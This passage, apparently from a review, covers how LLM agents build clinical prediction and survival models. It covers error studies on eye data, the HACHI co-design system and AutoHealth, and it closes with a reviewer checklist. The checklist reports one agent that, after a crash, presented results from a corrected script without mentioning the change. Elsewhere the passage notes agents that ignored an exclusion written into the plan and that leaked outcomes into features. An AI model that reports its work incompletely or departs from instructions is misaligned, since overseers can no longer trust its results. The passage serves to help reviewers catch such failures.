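In survival tasks, some patients leave the study before anyone knows whether they will die, so the analysis has to treat them as censored, meaning observed only up to that point. In eight of 79 valid survival submissions, part of the model mishandled these patients, for example by counting them as deaths. All eight submissions still beat the simple baseline.

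*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) looked for such errors in a clinical analysis whose correct answer the researchers already knew. They gave the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, data on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. In 18 of 27 runs, they asked it to carry out a survival analysis, giving it either a general aim or a detailed plan. In the other nine, they asked it only for research questions.

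When the agent worked from the general aim, all six runs in two of the three versions of Claude's software included 5,794 eyes for the main outcome instead of 5,978. The code used a strict inequality, which dropped the cases exactly at the boundary. Repeating the analysis with the same version would not have exposed the mistake, because every run contained it.

With a detailed plan, the number of eyes was correct in seven of the eight runs that finished. But most of the runs included the number of injections in the model, despite an instruction in the plan to leave it out and an explanation of why. In one run, the agent switched from R to Python and split the follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. The C-index from that run was 0.867 instead of the correct 0.749.

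The quality of the agent's written plan did not predict the quality of its code. Two of the best plans led to two of the worst analyses. None of the original runs tested the main assumption of the Cox model, although 17 of 18 runs did so when the researchers later asked.

This was one dataset and one model, and the data were already clean. The task was to estimate associations, not to build a prediction model. Claude could also retrieve some of the published results, though its wrong cohort sizes suggest that it was not copying them. The errors are still relevant to prediction, because both kinds of work require selecting patients and translating a plan into code.

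### Systems that bring in clinicians

*Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, in which clinicians and data scientists review an agent's model after each search and change the agent's instructions. The model is a logistic regression on the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about a patient's notes, such as whether a child lost consciousness.

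A language model pulls key phrases from the notes, and a regression finds the phrases most strongly associated with the outcome. The language model then proposes new questions and answers them for every patient. The software replaces an existing question only if a new one raises the validation AUROC.

The first test involved children with head injuries at two campuses of one hospital. The initial data covered 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without, and the model had five questions.

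| Round | Problem the team had found | Change | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Default instructions | 0.92, then 0.88 on cleaned data |
| 2 | The model asked about a "brain bleed" and about whether the note mentioned a coma score | Remove children who already had a diagnosis or scan result; ask about the child, not the note | 0.90 |
| 3 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Accept only effects in the expected direction | 0.90 |
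| 4 | The AUROC was 0.93 at one campus and 0.71 at the other | Give both campuses equal weight | 0.91 (0.93 and 0.86) |

The model is supposed to help doctors decide whether to order a scan, and that scan is usually how they learn of a brain bleed. The team had already excluded notes written after the scan, but half of the children in question had come from another emergency department with a diagnosis or scan result, and the notes for others still mentioned results. Removing these cases left 304 children with a brain injury. Filtering notes by time would not have been enough without someone who knew how patients reach the hospital.

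PECARN, the rule that doctors most often use for these children, had an AUROC of 0.75 when a language model applied it to the same notes. At similar sensitivity, HACHI's model correctly cleared 81% of children without a brain injury, compared with 56% for PECARN. But HACHI's model missed 9% of the injuries and PECARN missed 6%, which matters because doctors use PECARN mainly to avoid missing any.

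In the second test, HACHI predicted kidney injury after surgery in 1,600 adults. The first round's instructions covered only patient characteristics, and the AUROC was 0.60. In the second round, the clinicians told the agent to also consider the type of surgery, and the AUROC rose to 0.70. In the third, more precise questions and a prompt to consider medication raised it to 0.73. On patients from a later period, the models from the three rounds had AUROCs of 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, compared with 0.67 for an existing risk index.

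The result from the later period is stronger evidence than the one from the head injury study, where the team saw results on the held-out children between rounds and changed the method in response. The final 0.91 in that study is therefore probably a little too high. Both datasets started with equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, so the models would overestimate risk on a ward until someone corrected them for the true rate. The reviews took one to two hours per round. According to UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026), the team still plans to test HACHI's models in real clinical settings.

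Other systems limit what the agent may build. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026), a language model proposes simple rules for a bedside checklist that gives one point for each rule a patient meets. The model receives summary statistics but no patient records. Ordinary software discards rules that predict poorly or overlap too much with others, a second language model rejects medically implausible ones, and a third assembles the checklist.

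The checklists had an average AUROC of 0.71 on eight hospital prediction tasks, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.68 for the best earlier automated method of building short scores. A language model without the software checks and the feedback from the data reached 0.59.

Clinicians judged only the finished checklists. Eighteen compared them with scores from that earlier method, assuming that both predicted equally well, and 67% preferred the checklists overall. The software chooses the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, a method that Van Calster and colleagues advise against.

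*AutoHealth* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to need minimal human intervention. One agent coordinates four others that explore the data, design the experiment, write the code and report the results. The system tries to improve its uncertainty estimates as well as its accuracy. It completed all 17 health prediction tasks in the study and on average outperformed rival systems by 29.2% in prediction and 50.2% in uncertainty estimation. These averages combine very different tasks, with data ranging from tables to sound recordings, so they are weak evidence of how well the system would model mortality at one hospital.

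AutoHealth's data agent may recommend weighted training for rare outcomes, so a user has to check that the system corrects the predicted risks afterwards. Zhou and colleagues cite a July 2026 preprint by Dhingra and colleagues, in which agents revised cardiovascular prediction models and the researchers tested the revised models on outside cohorts.

### A checklist for the reviewer

The reviewer should be able to read the code and should work with a clinician who knows the ward. Each check below would have caught a failure in one of these studies.

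1. Count the patients at every step of the selection, and look at those exactly on a boundary. The agents that analysed the eye data lost 184 eyes to one inequality sign.
2. Trace every feature back to its source and the time it became available, as LeakBench's checker does. Look for the outcome column inside averages and other summaries, where AI Scientist v2 had put it.
3. Confirm that each feature will exist for new patients. In one diabetes run, AIDE built features from patient identifiers that the test data did not contain, and its AUROC fell to 0.442.
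4. Delete everything after the prediction time and rerun the code. Any prediction that changes has used later information, as in three of AIDE's sepsis runs.
5. Keep the test outcomes where the agent cannot reach them, and score its final model once. AIDE's own validation scores were 0.047 higher on average than its test scores.
6. Compare the average predicted risk with the observed death rate. An average near 50% at a hospital where 5% of patients die points to ranks or uncorrected weights.
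7. Compare the model's formula with the written plan, line by line. The injection count appeared in the eye models although the plan excluded it.
8. For survival models, check what the code does with patients whose follow-up ended early, in every part of an ensemble.
9. Ask a clinician whether each effect points in a plausible direction. One agent got an effect backwards in the eye data and then wrote a confident explanation for it.
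10. Score the model separately by hospital, age and sex. The agents in Auto-MD-bench checked age or sex in only six of 168 valid runs, although the oldest third of patients had the lowest AUROC in every valid run of the four intensive care mortality tasks.
11. Rerun the final code from the beginning and compare the output with the reported results. After one crash in the eye study, the agent reported results from a corrected script without mentioning the change.
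12. Fit a simple model with fixed settings to the same data. On six of the 15 tasks in Auto-MD-bench, AIDE's average score was lower than that of such a model.
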